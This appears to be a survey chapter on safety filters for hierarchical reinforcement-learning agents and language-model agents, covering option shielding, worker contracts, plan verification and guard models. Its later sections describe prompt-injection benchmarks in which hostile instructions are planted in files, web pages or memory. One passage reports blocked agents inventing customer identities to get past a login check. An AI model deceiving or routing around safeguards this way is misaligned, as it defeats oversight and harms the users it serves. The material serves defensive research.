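Ascari and colleagues' method, Probabilistic Option Shielding, builds on a way of judging single actions from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023). A designer writes a short program that combines logical rules with probabilities. In one example, a car's sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and under one of the program's rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating has a $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ chance of causing a crash, and so a 0.28 chance of being safe. The program needs rules about safety but no full model of the environment. However, it usually covers only the next step.

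To judge a whole option, Ascari and colleagues multiply the safety of the steps along a run and average the result over all the runs that the option could produce:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $T_o$ is the number of steps that option $o$ takes. Suppose option B takes six steps, each with a safety of 0.999, so its overall safety is $0.999^6$, or about 0.994. Option A also takes six steps, and five of them have the same safety of 0.999, but one passes close to a group of pedestrians and has a safety of only 0.05. The product for A is therefore about 0.05. The average over A's steps is 0.84, which greatly overstates the option's safety. ITES uses this kind of average over the route when it trains its worker.

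The product of the per-step safety probabilities equals the probability of a safe run only if the steps are independent once the route is fixed. Suppose a robot spends six steps beside a crate that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each step is safe with probability 0.9, so the product is about 0.53. But a crate that is harmless at the first step is still harmless at the sixth, so the true probability is 0.9. Here the product makes the filter too cautious because it underestimates safety.

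Nobody has to list the runs, because the safety of an option in one state follows from its safety in the next:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

The worker takes action $a$ and arrives in state $s'$, where the option ends with probability $\beta_o(s')$. If the option is sure to end there, the large bracket equals 1 and only the current step counts. If it is sure to continue, the bracket equals the chance that the worker carries out the rest of the option safely.

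This equation defines the answer in terms of itself, so it might have no solution or several. Ascari and colleagues prove that it has exactly one if there is a number $N$ such that the option always ends within $N$ steps from any starting state. A computer can then find the solution by starting with any guesses between 0 and 1 and applying the right-hand side at most $N$ times. After $N$ rounds, the initial guesses could affect the result only through runs of the option that are still going after $N$ steps, and there are none.

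Without a limit on an option's duration, the equation may not have a unique solution. For example, if an option waits forever in a perfectly safe state, the equation only requires the safety of that state to equal itself, so every number from 0 to 1 satisfies it. A designer can avoid this by giving each option a maximum duration and including the elapsed time in the state.

Calculating the average exactly would still require the environment's transition probabilities. The method therefore learns from experience by temporal-difference learning, which corrects the estimate for one state using the estimate for the next. Let $q(s,o)$ be the current estimate for option $o$ in state $s$. After each step the method computes a target

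$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\big[\beta_o(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta_o(s_{t+1}))\,q(s_{t+1},o)\big]$$

and replaces $q(s_t,o)$ with a weighted average of the old estimate and the target, in which the step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\alpha)\,q(s_t,o) + \alpha\,y_t.$$

Suppose the estimate in the current state is 0.5, the step has a safety of 0.999, and the option continues to a state with an estimate of 0.05. The target is about 0.05, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.455. Over many runs, low estimates spread backwards from a hazard to the intersections where the manager chooses. The table or neural network that stores these estimates is called a safety critic.

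### Why a low estimate does not ban an option

The filter uses these estimates to reweight the manager's choices. If the manager prefers A to B by 0.7 to 0.3, multiplying each preference by that option's estimated probability of safe execution gives $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ for A and $0.3 \times 0.994 \approx 0.298$ for B. After rescaling, the manager still picks A about 10.5% of the time. If it faces the same choice ten times, it has a 67% chance of picking A at least once.

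The filter raises the chance that the manager's next option runs safely from 33% to 89%. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a single decision less safe. Let $p$ be the safety of an option drawn according to the manager's preferences. The chance of a safe choice is $\mathbb{E}[p]$ before reweighting and $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$ afterwards. The difference is the variance of $p$ divided by its mean, which can't be negative. The proof assumes that the safety figures are correct. If a critic's figures for A and B are swapped, reweighting makes the manager choose A more often.

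Training can also undo the effect of reweighting. If A brings a higher reward, the manager may learn to prefer it more strongly, and once its preference for A reaches about 98%, it picks A 70% of the time even after reweighting. Yang and colleagues recognise that, for single actions, training may encourage unsafe but rewarding choices when safety is uncertain, so they add a penalty of $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, where $\pi^+$ is the policy after reweighting. The penalty is zero only if the policy is completely safe. A designer chooses the penalty's weight, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

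A designer can ban every option whose estimated chance of safe execution falls below a threshold, then reweight the rest. With a threshold of 0.9, the manager could never choose A. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such a threshold to single actions, as does Pranger and Könighofer's software. The agent may still reach a state where no action meets the threshold.

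Options can have the same problem. The estimate for B covers only what happens before the hand-back, so an option with a safety of 0.994 may take the worker to a place where every available option is dangerous. The set $K$ excludes such places, but the critic's estimate does not account for them.

### Tests in a simulated town

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid, where a car must reach a fixed goal. The larger of the two maps has 43×43 cells and includes a military zone that the car must never enter. Half of the episodes, chosen at random, take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route and the car must take a long detour. The smaller map has 23×23 cells and no military zone, but at each step there is a 30% chance that the car repeats its previous move instead of the one it chose. An episode ends when the car reaches the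 goal, breaks a safety rule or runs out of time.

The researchers trained every method for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. Two of the five comparison methods choose single moves, one without a shield and the other with the one-step logic shield. The other three choose among the same four options as the new method. One has no safety mechanism, one receives a penalty for violations, and one has a cost limit enforced by a Lagrange multiplier. The new method has two versions, one in which the critic is ready before the manager starts training and one in which both learn at the same time.

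| Map | Comparison method | Fewer violations, pretrained critic | Fewer violations, critic learning online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no safety mechanism | nearly 100% | 87% |
| Large | Options, cost limit | nearly 100% | 83% |
| With random moves | Single moves, logic shield | 98% | 75% |
| With random moves | Options, cost limit | 99% | 80% |
| With random moves | Options, penalty | 99% | 79% |

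The new method also learned to reach the goal on both maps. On the large map, the two single-move methods and the method with a penalty had few violations but never learned the task. In the tuning runs, even a penalty of 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, prevented the manager from ever reaching it.

The comparison with the one-step shield is the best evidence for judging whole options. A one-step shield rejects a move only when the car is already next to a pedestrian, and by then an attempt to stop has a 30% chance of failing. The critic estimates a low chance of driving up that street safely, so the manager usually chooses another route.

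The percentages don't show how many violations remained. In tuning runs with three seeds, the method with a cost limit averaged 773 violations on the large map. If its total was similar in the main comparison, the version that learned online still had about 130. The test was also fairly easy for the critic, because the safety rules were correct, the sensors had no noise, and each option was a fixed program that drove to the next intersection.

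### When the estimate goes out of date

The definition of an option's safety does not involve the manager's policy, so several managers can use the same critic. However, its estimates may be poor for options that earlier managers rarely tried.

A change in the worker alters the correct values. Suppose an option takes a single step, and retraining the worker lowers the chance that it carries out the option safely from 0.994 to 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the option must run eight times before the estimate falls below 0.5, and most of those runs will be unsafe. Ascari and colleagues did not have this problem because their workers never changed. In a system that trains both levels together, the critic would always lag behind the worker.

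Learning online causes violations for a similar reason. The table version of the critic starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every option, and reweighting has no effect when all the estimates are equal. The critic learns that an option is dangerous only when the worker runs it. Pretraining moves this experience to an earlier phase, which does no harm in a simulator, but on a real street the car would still have to take the dangerous options.

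The logic program can help reduce these violations. If it gives the worker's next action a safety of zero, the target is zero whatever happens afterwards, so the designer could stop the worker just before that action and record the zero.

### Contracts between workers

Neary and colleagues treat each worker as a component with a specification, much as an engineer treats a motor or a pump. The specification for worker $c$ has four parts:

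- entry conditions $\mathcal{I}_c$, the states in which the worker may start;
- exit conditions $\mathcal{F}_c$, the states that it has to reach;
- a time limit $T_c$;
- a minimum probability of success, $p_c$.

The worker meets its specification if, from every state in $\mathcal{I}_c$, it reaches $\mathcal{F}_c$ within $T_c$ steps with probability at least $p_c$. The manager can then plan with a simple model in which each command leads to the worker's exit with probability $p_c$ and to a permanent failure state otherwise.

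The workers must also fit together. A collection is composable if, for any workers $c$ and $c'$,

$$\mathcal{F}_c \subseteq \mathcal{I}_{c'} \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal{F}_c \cap \mathcal{I}_{c'} = \emptyset.$$

If one worker can finish in a state where another may start, the second must be able to start from every state in which the first may finish. Suppose a worker may stop anywhere in a doorway, but the worker for the next room can start only from the left half. The pair is not composable, because the first worker could succeed and leave the manager without a usable command. In one experiment, a worker has to roll a ball to within half a metre of a point and slow it to at most 0.5 metres per second. Without the speed limit, the next worker might receive a ball that it could not control.

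Neary and colleagues prove that if the workers are composable and all of them meet their specifications, the real system completes its task at least as often as the simple model predicts:

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(\text{reach the goal}) \;\ge\; \Pr_{\text{model}}(\text{reach the goal}).$$

The proof takes the commands in order. The first worker starts from one of its entry states, so it succeeds with probability at least $p_{c_1}$. The next worker can start from any state in the first worker's exit region, and it succeeds from there with probability at least $p_{c_2}$. The chance that both succeed is therefore at least $p_{c_1} p_{c_2}$, and the same step extends the bound to each later command. The proof does not assume that the workers' failures are independent, because each minimum holds for every entry state.

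### Crossing the labyrinth

In the main experiment, an agent must succeed in crossing a labyrinth at least 95% of the time. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the run as a failure. Each action has a 10% chance of going wrong. Twelve workers are available, and the shortest route needs four of them in sequence. If all four had the same success rate, each would need a rate of at least $0.95^{1/4}$, or about 0.987.

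The minimums can differ between workers. Neary and colleagues use an optimisation program to look for the lowest set of minimums that still allows some plan to reach 95%. They rerun it as the workers improve. After 600,000 training steps, the minimums were about 97% for two workers on the shortest route and nearly 100% for the other two.

One of these workers had to cross a lava room and succeeded at a rate of only 0.88 after using its whole training budget. Even if the other three workers never failed, the system's success rate would have been limited to 88%. The program therefore switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five workers, each required to succeed at a rate of 0.99. This was just enough, since $0.99^5$ is about 0.951, and the system met its target.

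The results were similar when the agent had only a camera image of its immediate surroundings. The worker in the same lava room reached 0.94, which gave a predicted total of 0.91, and the program again chose the longer route. In both versions, the estimate filtered the manager's commands by removing one that this worker did not carry out reliably enough.

Specifications also make it possible to reuse workers. Neary and colleagues built four more labyrinths from the same six rooms and trained on them one after another. By the fourth, every worker on the chosen route had already learned its room in an earlier labyrinth, so before the agent had taken a step in the new one, the planner could predict that the system would meet the 95% requirement.

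### Reaching the exit and staying safe

The specification covers only the exit and the time limit. In the 3×3 grid, the worker that takes the shortest path from 4 to 6 always crosses the unsafe centre, yet it meets the specification "reach 6 within two moves" with probability 1. The theorem would hold for a plan that used this worker, even though the plan would be unsafe.

In the labyrinth, touching lava ends the run, so the probability that an agent reaches the exit is also the probability that it gets there safely. Many real hazards don't stop a robot, however. It can scrape a wall or pass too close to a person and still arrive on time. To apply the theorem to such hazards, the evaluator has to end each test run at the first violation and count it as a failure.

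Probabilistic Option Shielding needs no such rule, because a step with a safety of zero makes the whole product zero, even if the worker later finishes the option. But its estimate does not measure whether the worker completed its task, so a worker that never moves could get a perfect score.

A success rate can also understate safety. A worker that runs out of time has failed its specification but may have done no harm. If 5% of runs fail, the share of all runs that end in lava could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. The theorem does not cover what happens after a timeout either, so the agent needs a safe way to stop wherever it is.

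### What the measurements can support

The theorem requires a minimum success rate that holds for every entry state. Neary and colleagues instead estimated each worker's average success rate from 300 runs that started in randomly chosen entry states. If a worker always succeeds from nine of its ten entry states and half the time from the tenth, its average is 95% but its minimum is 50%.

Chance also affects the measurements. If a worker succeeds in 296 of 300 runs, its measured rate is 98.7%, but at 95% confidence its true rate could be as low as about 97%. Four workers, each with a true rate of 97%, would all succeed only 89% of the time. The predictions in the experiments were close to the measured success of the whole system, so the estimates were good enough for planning, but they do not prove that the system meets the 95% requirement.

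*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) makes avoiding hazards part of the worker's goal. A worker succeeds if it leaves its room by the chosen exit without entering a bad state. The planner also records which door the agent entered through, since a worker that is safe when it starts from one door may be unsafe when it starts from another.

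Their method learns a small model of each room together with the worker, and a planner calculates the chance of success in that model. The guarantee limits how far the calculation can be from the truth. Let $L$ be the average error in the model's predictions of the next state and let $\bar T$ be the average length of an episode. Then the error in the calculated value is at most

$$\frac{L\,\bar T}{1-\gamma}.$$

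The value is a success rate in which reaching the goal after $n$ steps scores $\gamma^n$, so later successes count for less. Test runs give an upper bound on $L$ that holds with high probability, without requiring knowledge of the environment's exact probabilities.

In the experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.99 and the estimates of $L$ for the four workers ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The limit on the error is therefore at least 48, even for an episode of one step. The error can't exceed 1 anyway, because it is the difference between two values that lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee gives no information. For episodes of 50 steps, the limit would fall below 1 only if $L$ were below 0.0002.

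When the planner combines the rooms, its choices produce a different mixture of entry states from the one each worker started from in training. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantee can still hold if training covers every entry state that occurs in use. The error limit then includes a factor that can be as large as the greatest ratio between an entry state's frequencies in use and in training, raised to the power of the number of states. If that ratio is 2 and there are only ten states, the factor can reach 1,024.

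The case study was a grid of rooms with moving adversaries. The agent lost a life each time it met an adversary and failed when it ran out of lives.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Reached the goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
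| 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

A single policy for the whole grid did not learn to reach the goal, so splitting the task into rooms helped. Every predicted value in the table was too high, in one case by a factor of about 43 and in the largest grid by a factor of several hundred, although the paper describes the observed values as close to the predicted ones. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a filter because they lead it to approve commands that should fail the test. The success rates also include runs in which an adversary caught the agent, as long as the agent had a life left.

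A stronger guarantee is possible if the designer knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train each worker together with a certificate, a function $V$ that is never negative. $V$ is at most 1 wherever the worker may start and at least $\lambda > 1$ in every unsafe state, and it must fall on average at each step until the worker reaches its target. The worker therefore has at most a $1/\lambda$ chance of entering an unsafe state before it reaches its target. To certify the 0.987 probability of safety that each of four workers needs, $\lambda$ must be nearly 80.

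This certificate may rise occasionally, which allows for random disturbances, whereas MFNLC's Lyapunov function has to fall at every step. The certificate covers every entry state and has no time limit, while test runs cover only the states and times they sample. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter limit than $1/\lambda$, because a plan with many workers needs each one to succeed with very high probability. They tested the method in a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances.

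### Small risks over many commands

Suppose a worker has a 99% chance of carrying out each command safely, and the risks are independent. If the manager issues 100 commands, the chance that the worker carries out all of them safely is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require a chance of about 99.95% per command. To support the per-command figure at 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to observe about 5,800 test runs without a failure.

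The chance that all 100 commands are safe depends on how the failures are related. Suppose a worker never fails in 99% of buildings and always fails in the remaining 1%. Its average safety is again 0.99, but it has a 99% chance of carrying out all 100 commands safely in a randomly chosen building. A filter can't rely on that higher figure without information about why the worker fails. If each command has a safety of at least 0.99 whatever happened before it, the lowest possible chance that all 100 are safe is about 37%.

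A fixed threshold for each command ignores how much risk the manager has already taken. Heck and colleagues describe two single-action shields that keep a record. Both must make an assumption about what the agent would have done in situations that did not occur. The optimistic shield assumes the safest choices, and the pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous ones.

In the coin-toss example, the optimistic shield allows the bad route in the east wing because its estimate treats the robot as safe in the west. It also allows the bad route in the west wing, for the corresponding reason, and a robot that takes the bad route in both wings fails every time. The pessimistic shield blocks the bad route in both wings, which keeps the robot safe but leaves the whole risk allowance unused. In experiments, the pessimistic shield allowed the same actions as a shield that permits no avoidable risk,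 while the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

Another approach is to use a risk budget, like the one in the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds information about this budget to the state and guarantees safety during and after training, but the designer has to know the probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) works without a known model, but its rules for passing on the budget hold only approximately.

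A manager could keep a similar account of its commands. If the remaining budget is $b$ and the next command has a risk of $r$, the budget after a safe run is

$$b' = \frac{b-r}{1-r}.$$

With a risk budget of 5% and a risk of 1% for each command, 4.04% remains after the first safe run and about 0.1% after the fifth. The manager then can't issue another command with a 1% risk and has to choose one with almost no risk, such as telling the worker to stay where it is.

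## Checking the plans of language-model agents

Many current agents use a language model as the manager. It writes its commands in words, such as "walk to the bathroom" or "cancel reservation RES123", and the worker may be a robot skill, a software tool or another language model. To filter these commands, someone has to turn the designer's rules into a form that a program can check, and the filter has to work out what each command will do.

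### English rules and an automaton

Yang, Raman and colleagues built an early filter of this kind for household robots that GPT-4 controlled, which they described in *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023). It works as follows:

1. A designer writes a rule in English, such as "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge".
2. A language model replaces the objects with names from a fixed vocabulary and turns the sentence into an LTL formula.
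3. A person who knows LTL checks the formula.
4. The program joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton.
5. When GPT-4 proposes an action, the program works out which propositions the action would change and runs the change through the automaton. If the action would break a rule, the program removes it.
6. GPT-4 receives an explanation of the violation and proposes another action.

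Without the explanation, the model would probably suggest something similar again. In one example, the robot has to reach the toilet, but it must visit the living room before the bathroom and the bedroom before the living room. The model first proposes the bathroom, then proposes the living room after one correction, and sends the robot to the bedroom after a second.

The third step is important because a translation can look right and mean something else. In the pie example, the formula is

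$$\neg\,\text{grabbed(pie)}\;\;\mathbf{U}\;\;\text{in(salmon, freezer)}.$$

The formula refers to a freezer instead of a fridge. Like the first version of the badge rule, it also requires the robot to put the fish away eventually, even if the robot never touches the pie. In a longer example, Yang and colleagues use a weaker form of "until" that drops this requirement.

The filter also stops the model from declaring a task finished while a required action remains. One rule requires the robot to visit the television after putting a book on the shelf, so the filter rejects "done" until the robot has made the visit. Any earlier action passes if some later sequence of labels could still satisfy the rules. The automaton does not show whether the robot can produce that sequence. The filter would let a robot without a badge enter the goods lift that leads straight to the lab, because fetching a badge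 before entering the lab is still logically possible.

The main experiment used 20 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, each with one to five rules. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot visited four rooms. The other also covered objects, with rules such as closing the fridge after opening it. Every prompt included a worked example with the correct actions for the task, so the main difficulty was obeying the rules.

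| Version | Room rules: success | Room rules: safe | Object rules: success | Object rules: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Filter, formulas not checked by a person | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Filter, formulas checked by a person | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The filter clearly worked better than putting the rules in the prompt, and the human check accounted for much of its success. However, the filter took object locations and states directly from the simulator, so the perfect safety scores don't reflect perception mistakes, such as failing to notice that the fridge is open. In a demonstration with a four-legged Spot robot and up to ten rules per task, the filter again kept every run safe, but the researchers assumed that nothing would fail mechanically.

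Newer language models have not removed the need for a human check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies and identifies specification as the bottleneck. On a benchmark for translating English into a standard planning language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These figures are for whole planning problems, which are harder to translate than a single rule about rooms. A verifier can't detect a mistranslation, because it checks the plan against whatever formula it receives.

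### Verifying a plan before the first tool call

The Safety Chip considers one action at a time, whereas *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The system is for agents that handle tasks such as airline bookings and file editing. Each tool has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool's contract, for example, may require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number as output.

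Separate policy rules govern sequences of calls. An airline may allow a cancellation only if the passenger has not yet flown any part of the booking. In Soteria, this becomes a rule about the record of tool calls:

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\;\; c' \prec c,\;\; \text{id}(c') = \text{id}(c),\;\; \text{result}(c') = \text{true}.$$

Every cancellation $c$ needs an earlier check $c'$ that confirmed no flight on the same reservation has been flown. Other rules concern where a value came from. For instance, a refund amount must come from a reservation the agent has looked up, so the model cannot invent the amount.

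The language model writes its plan as a small program with branches. Let $\Sigma(s)$ describe everything that may be true when the plan reaches point $s$, given the branches taken and the postconditions of the tools called so far. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks three things:

- **Contracts.** If the plan calls tool $a$ with inputs $v$ when condition $g$ holds, then $\Sigma(s) \land g$ must imply the tool's precondition $P_a(v)$.
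- **Progress.** The plan must be able to reach every point in it, and wherever it branches, $\Sigma(s)$ must imply $g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n$, so at least one branch is always open.
- **Policy.** Every path to an end point must satisfy all the policy rules.

Suppose the plan looks up a reservation, calculates the hours since booking, cancels if at most 24 have passed and otherwise refuses. It passes the progress check because the two branches cover every number of hours, but it fails the policy check because no step checks whether the passenger has flown. Dafny reports the broken rule and the model revises the plan. The experiments allowed up to eight retries.

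The verifier checks every possible run of the plan, and it can enforce rules about actions the agent must take later. For example, one file-editing rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A filter that only blocks calls can't make the agent do this, but the verifier can reject any plan with a completed path that omits the read after the write.

Long plans are hard to write correctly, so the planner can use ready-made procedures, such as one for cancellations. Dafny has already verified each procedure, and the main plan relies only on the procedure's contract, much as Neary and colleagues' planner relied on the specifications of its workers. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with these procedures and in 38 of 60 without them.

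According to a survey by Dantas and colleagues, checks made before execution usually need a finite workflow specified in advance, and existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Soteria, which appeared after the survey's main search, relaxes the need to specify the workflow in advance by writing and verifying a new plan at each turn of a conversation, but it still rejects any plan that contains a loop.

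### When the executor departs from the plan

A second language model call, the executor, carries out the plan but may not follow it, so Soteria also checks each tool call just before it happens. It adds the proposed call to the record of past calls and blocks the call if the longer record would break a rule. In the usual mode, the executor can choose any call that passes, and the plan serves as a guide when a call is blocked. For example, if a customer asks about a second reservation halfway through a cancellation, the executor can look it up even though the plan does not mention it. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan.

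He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time on 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With ready-made procedures as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With checks on each call as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

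Verifying only the plan removed just a few violations. In the third version, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 10 of the 50 tasks, although nearly all its plans passed verification in the separate test of ready-made procedures. Most of these violations therefore probably occurred because the executor did not follow a verified plan.

The full system had no violations on 207 tasks with any of four language models, while no other method avoided violations on more than 93% of tasks. However, the evaluation counted violations of the same rules that the system enforces, and He and colleagues corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The perfect score therefore shows that the blocking works, but not that the rules state the airline's policy correctly.

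Task completion is a more independent measure. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks, while the best alternative completed 70%, even counting tasks completed with violations. On retail tasks the figures were 90% and 54%. But on the 43 file and document tasks, Soteria completed 19% and the same model without a guardrail completed 30%. More than half of the unguarded model's completions involved a violation, so Soteria still had the higher rate of safe success, 19% against 12%.

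The proof also assumes that each tool satisfies its contract. Soteria checks each postcondition after the call and stops the run if the result is wrong, but by then the tool has acted. A failed cancellation does little harm, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to reverse.

### Assigning a violation to the planner or the executor

*SafeMind* (2025) divides a household agent's work into four stages. The planner interprets the instruction, examines the scene and writes the plan, and the executor turns the plan into basic actions. The benchmark has 5,558 samples, each pairing an instruction with a computer-generated image. Each type of task targets one stage. The table gives the share of tasks without a violation for the best of five existing agent designs and for SafeMindAgent, a new design with safety checks at several stages. All the designs used GPT-4o.

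| Stage | Example of the hazard | Best existing design | SafeMindAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: instruction | Told to pour hot water near a dog | 29.8% | 58.1% |
| Planner: scene | Told to turn on a microwave with a cat inside | 42.2% | 72.8% |
| Planner: order of steps | Turning on the stove before filling the pot | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Executor: stated requirement | Pouring the oil too long after switching on the stove | 82.9% | 92.5% |

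SafeMindAgent averaged 71.9%, compared with 47.4% for the best existing design, and completed about as many of the harmless tasks as the most successful one. Part of this advantage may come from its list of 300 safety facts. The researchers drew these facts from tasks in the same benchmark, then left those tasks out of the test. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may have different rates.

The benchmark attributes violations to components by type of task, without diagnosing each run, so the table does not establish that planners cause most of the danger. If a planner lists the steps in a safe order and the executor swaps two of them, the violation still counts against the planner. To find out which component to fix, a designer would have to compare the plan with the actions in each failed run.

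Requirements about timing were the hardest to meet, especially for designs with a separate planner and executor. Suppose the oil must go into the pan within two steps of switching on the stove. A planner may write "switch on the stove" and then "add the oil", and a filter that counts the planner's steps would approve this plan. But if the bottle is in a cupboard, the executor has to walk to the cupboard, pick up the bottle, walk back and pour, so the oil goes in four actions after the stove is switched on.

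GPT-4o on its own met the stated requirements in 89.7% of tasks, more than any of the five existing designs built around it. The design that broke tasks down into the most levels met them in 37.6%. Dividing the work does not fully explain the lower scores, since two designs without a separate planner also did worse than GPT-4o alone.

Another language model graded the lists of actions, and no robot carried them out. An action such as "pour the oil" could therefore pass without evidence that a robot would pour it safely.

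### Completed tasks with unsafe steps

An office agent can also produce the document its user wanted and leak a password along the way. In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when someone tries to mislead the agent. They turned 76 ordinary office tasks into 328 test cases, each with a harmful instruction planted in one place, such as an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. They ran every case once with each of 20 combinations of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. One program checked whether the agent had delivered the requested file, and another looked for unsafe actions specified in advance.

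| Runs | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6,560 | 100% |
| Unsafe | 4,461 | 68.0% of all runs |
| Unsafe, but task completed | 4,344 | 97.4% of unsafe runs |
| Unsafe and completed, with no evidence in the delivered result | 810 | 18.6% of the row above |

Of the runs that completed the task, 71% were unsafe, so completion was almost no evidence of safety. Most of these 4,344 unsafe runs left some evidence in the result, but 810 left none, and a reviewer who examined only the result would have missed them. In 649 of those 810 runs, the records showed evidence in a tool call, in contact with an outside service or in a change to stored data. In the other 161, the evidence came only from earlier stages, such as planning.

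Every case contained an attack, so the 68% is not an estimate for everyday use. The smaller counts are less certain than the total because an automatic procedure decided which stages of a run contained evidence, and Zhou and colleagues had not validated its labels with independent human reviewers.

Checking the delivered file is an endpoint test run after the task, and like one run beforehand, it misses what the agent does along the way. If a manager delegates a task to another agent under a contract that covers only the finished file, that agent can satisfy the contract and still send confidential data to a stranger.

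### Judging each tool call

Soteria can block only what its written rules cover. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether a proposed tool call is dangerous, so it can also respond to risks that no rule covers. It filters each tool call, which is a command, before the tool runs.

Blocking unsafe actions does not necessarily lead agents to complete tasks safely. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a filter stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked one route, the agents looked for another, and some invented customer identities to get past the login check. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The evidence for it comes from this one study, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims their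 lowest rating for certainty.

The cost seems to depend partly on what happens after a block. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a guard that examines the user's request, the history and the proposed call. It judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack and how dangerous the call is. They tested a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the data that an agent reads:

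| Response to a dangerous call | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| Stop the run | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Explain the problem and let the agent continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Explaining the problem to the agent gave almost the same protection as stopping the run, but the agent completed twice as many tasks. In another test with a smaller agent, the attack success rate was 7% when the agent received the guard's full analysis and 26% when it received only a safety rating. This supports returning the reason for a rejection, as the Safety Chip does. However, the agent can ignore the advice, and Mou and colleagues report that agents sometimes fail to take it fully into account.

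A guard also flags some safe actions and misses some unsafe ones. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both errors in *StepGuard* by training the guard on pairs of runs that are identical up to one step, where one run takes a dangerous action and the other a safe one. They added harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the guard would not learn to reject a tool by its name. In a comparison of training methods, the final version correctly classified 78% of safe cases and 86% of unsafe ones.

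On AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77%, while the agent's completion rate for normal tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, which includes openly malicious requests, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell much further, from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues state that the guard gives no formal guarantee of safety. It most resembles a probability test whose estimates can be wrong.

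### What a worded step leaves open

All these filters depend on predicting what the worker will do with a command. In the Safety Chip's example, the predicted effect of "walk to bathroom" is that the robot will be in the bathroom. A filter that relies on this prediction can miss a forbidden room on the way, as can an automaton that receives labels only between decisions. The command has the same wording whichever route the worker takes, so a better language model would not solve the problem without information about the worker.

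How serious this is depends on the worker. A tool that looks up a reservation does one documented thing, so a contract can describe it almost completely. A robot skill needs a model of its movements, or measurements of how often it succeeds safely rather than just how often it succeeds, which is what HERAKLES measures.

Some software tools have effects that are as hard to predict as a robot's. A call that runs a script counts as one step in a plan even if the script deletes a thousand files. Soteria's strict mode would restrict the agent to making this call only where the plan allows it, but the script could still do something that the contract omits. A designer can replace the general tool with narrower ones, such as one that can delete only temporary files. The filter then has fewer possible effects to check, but the agent can do less.

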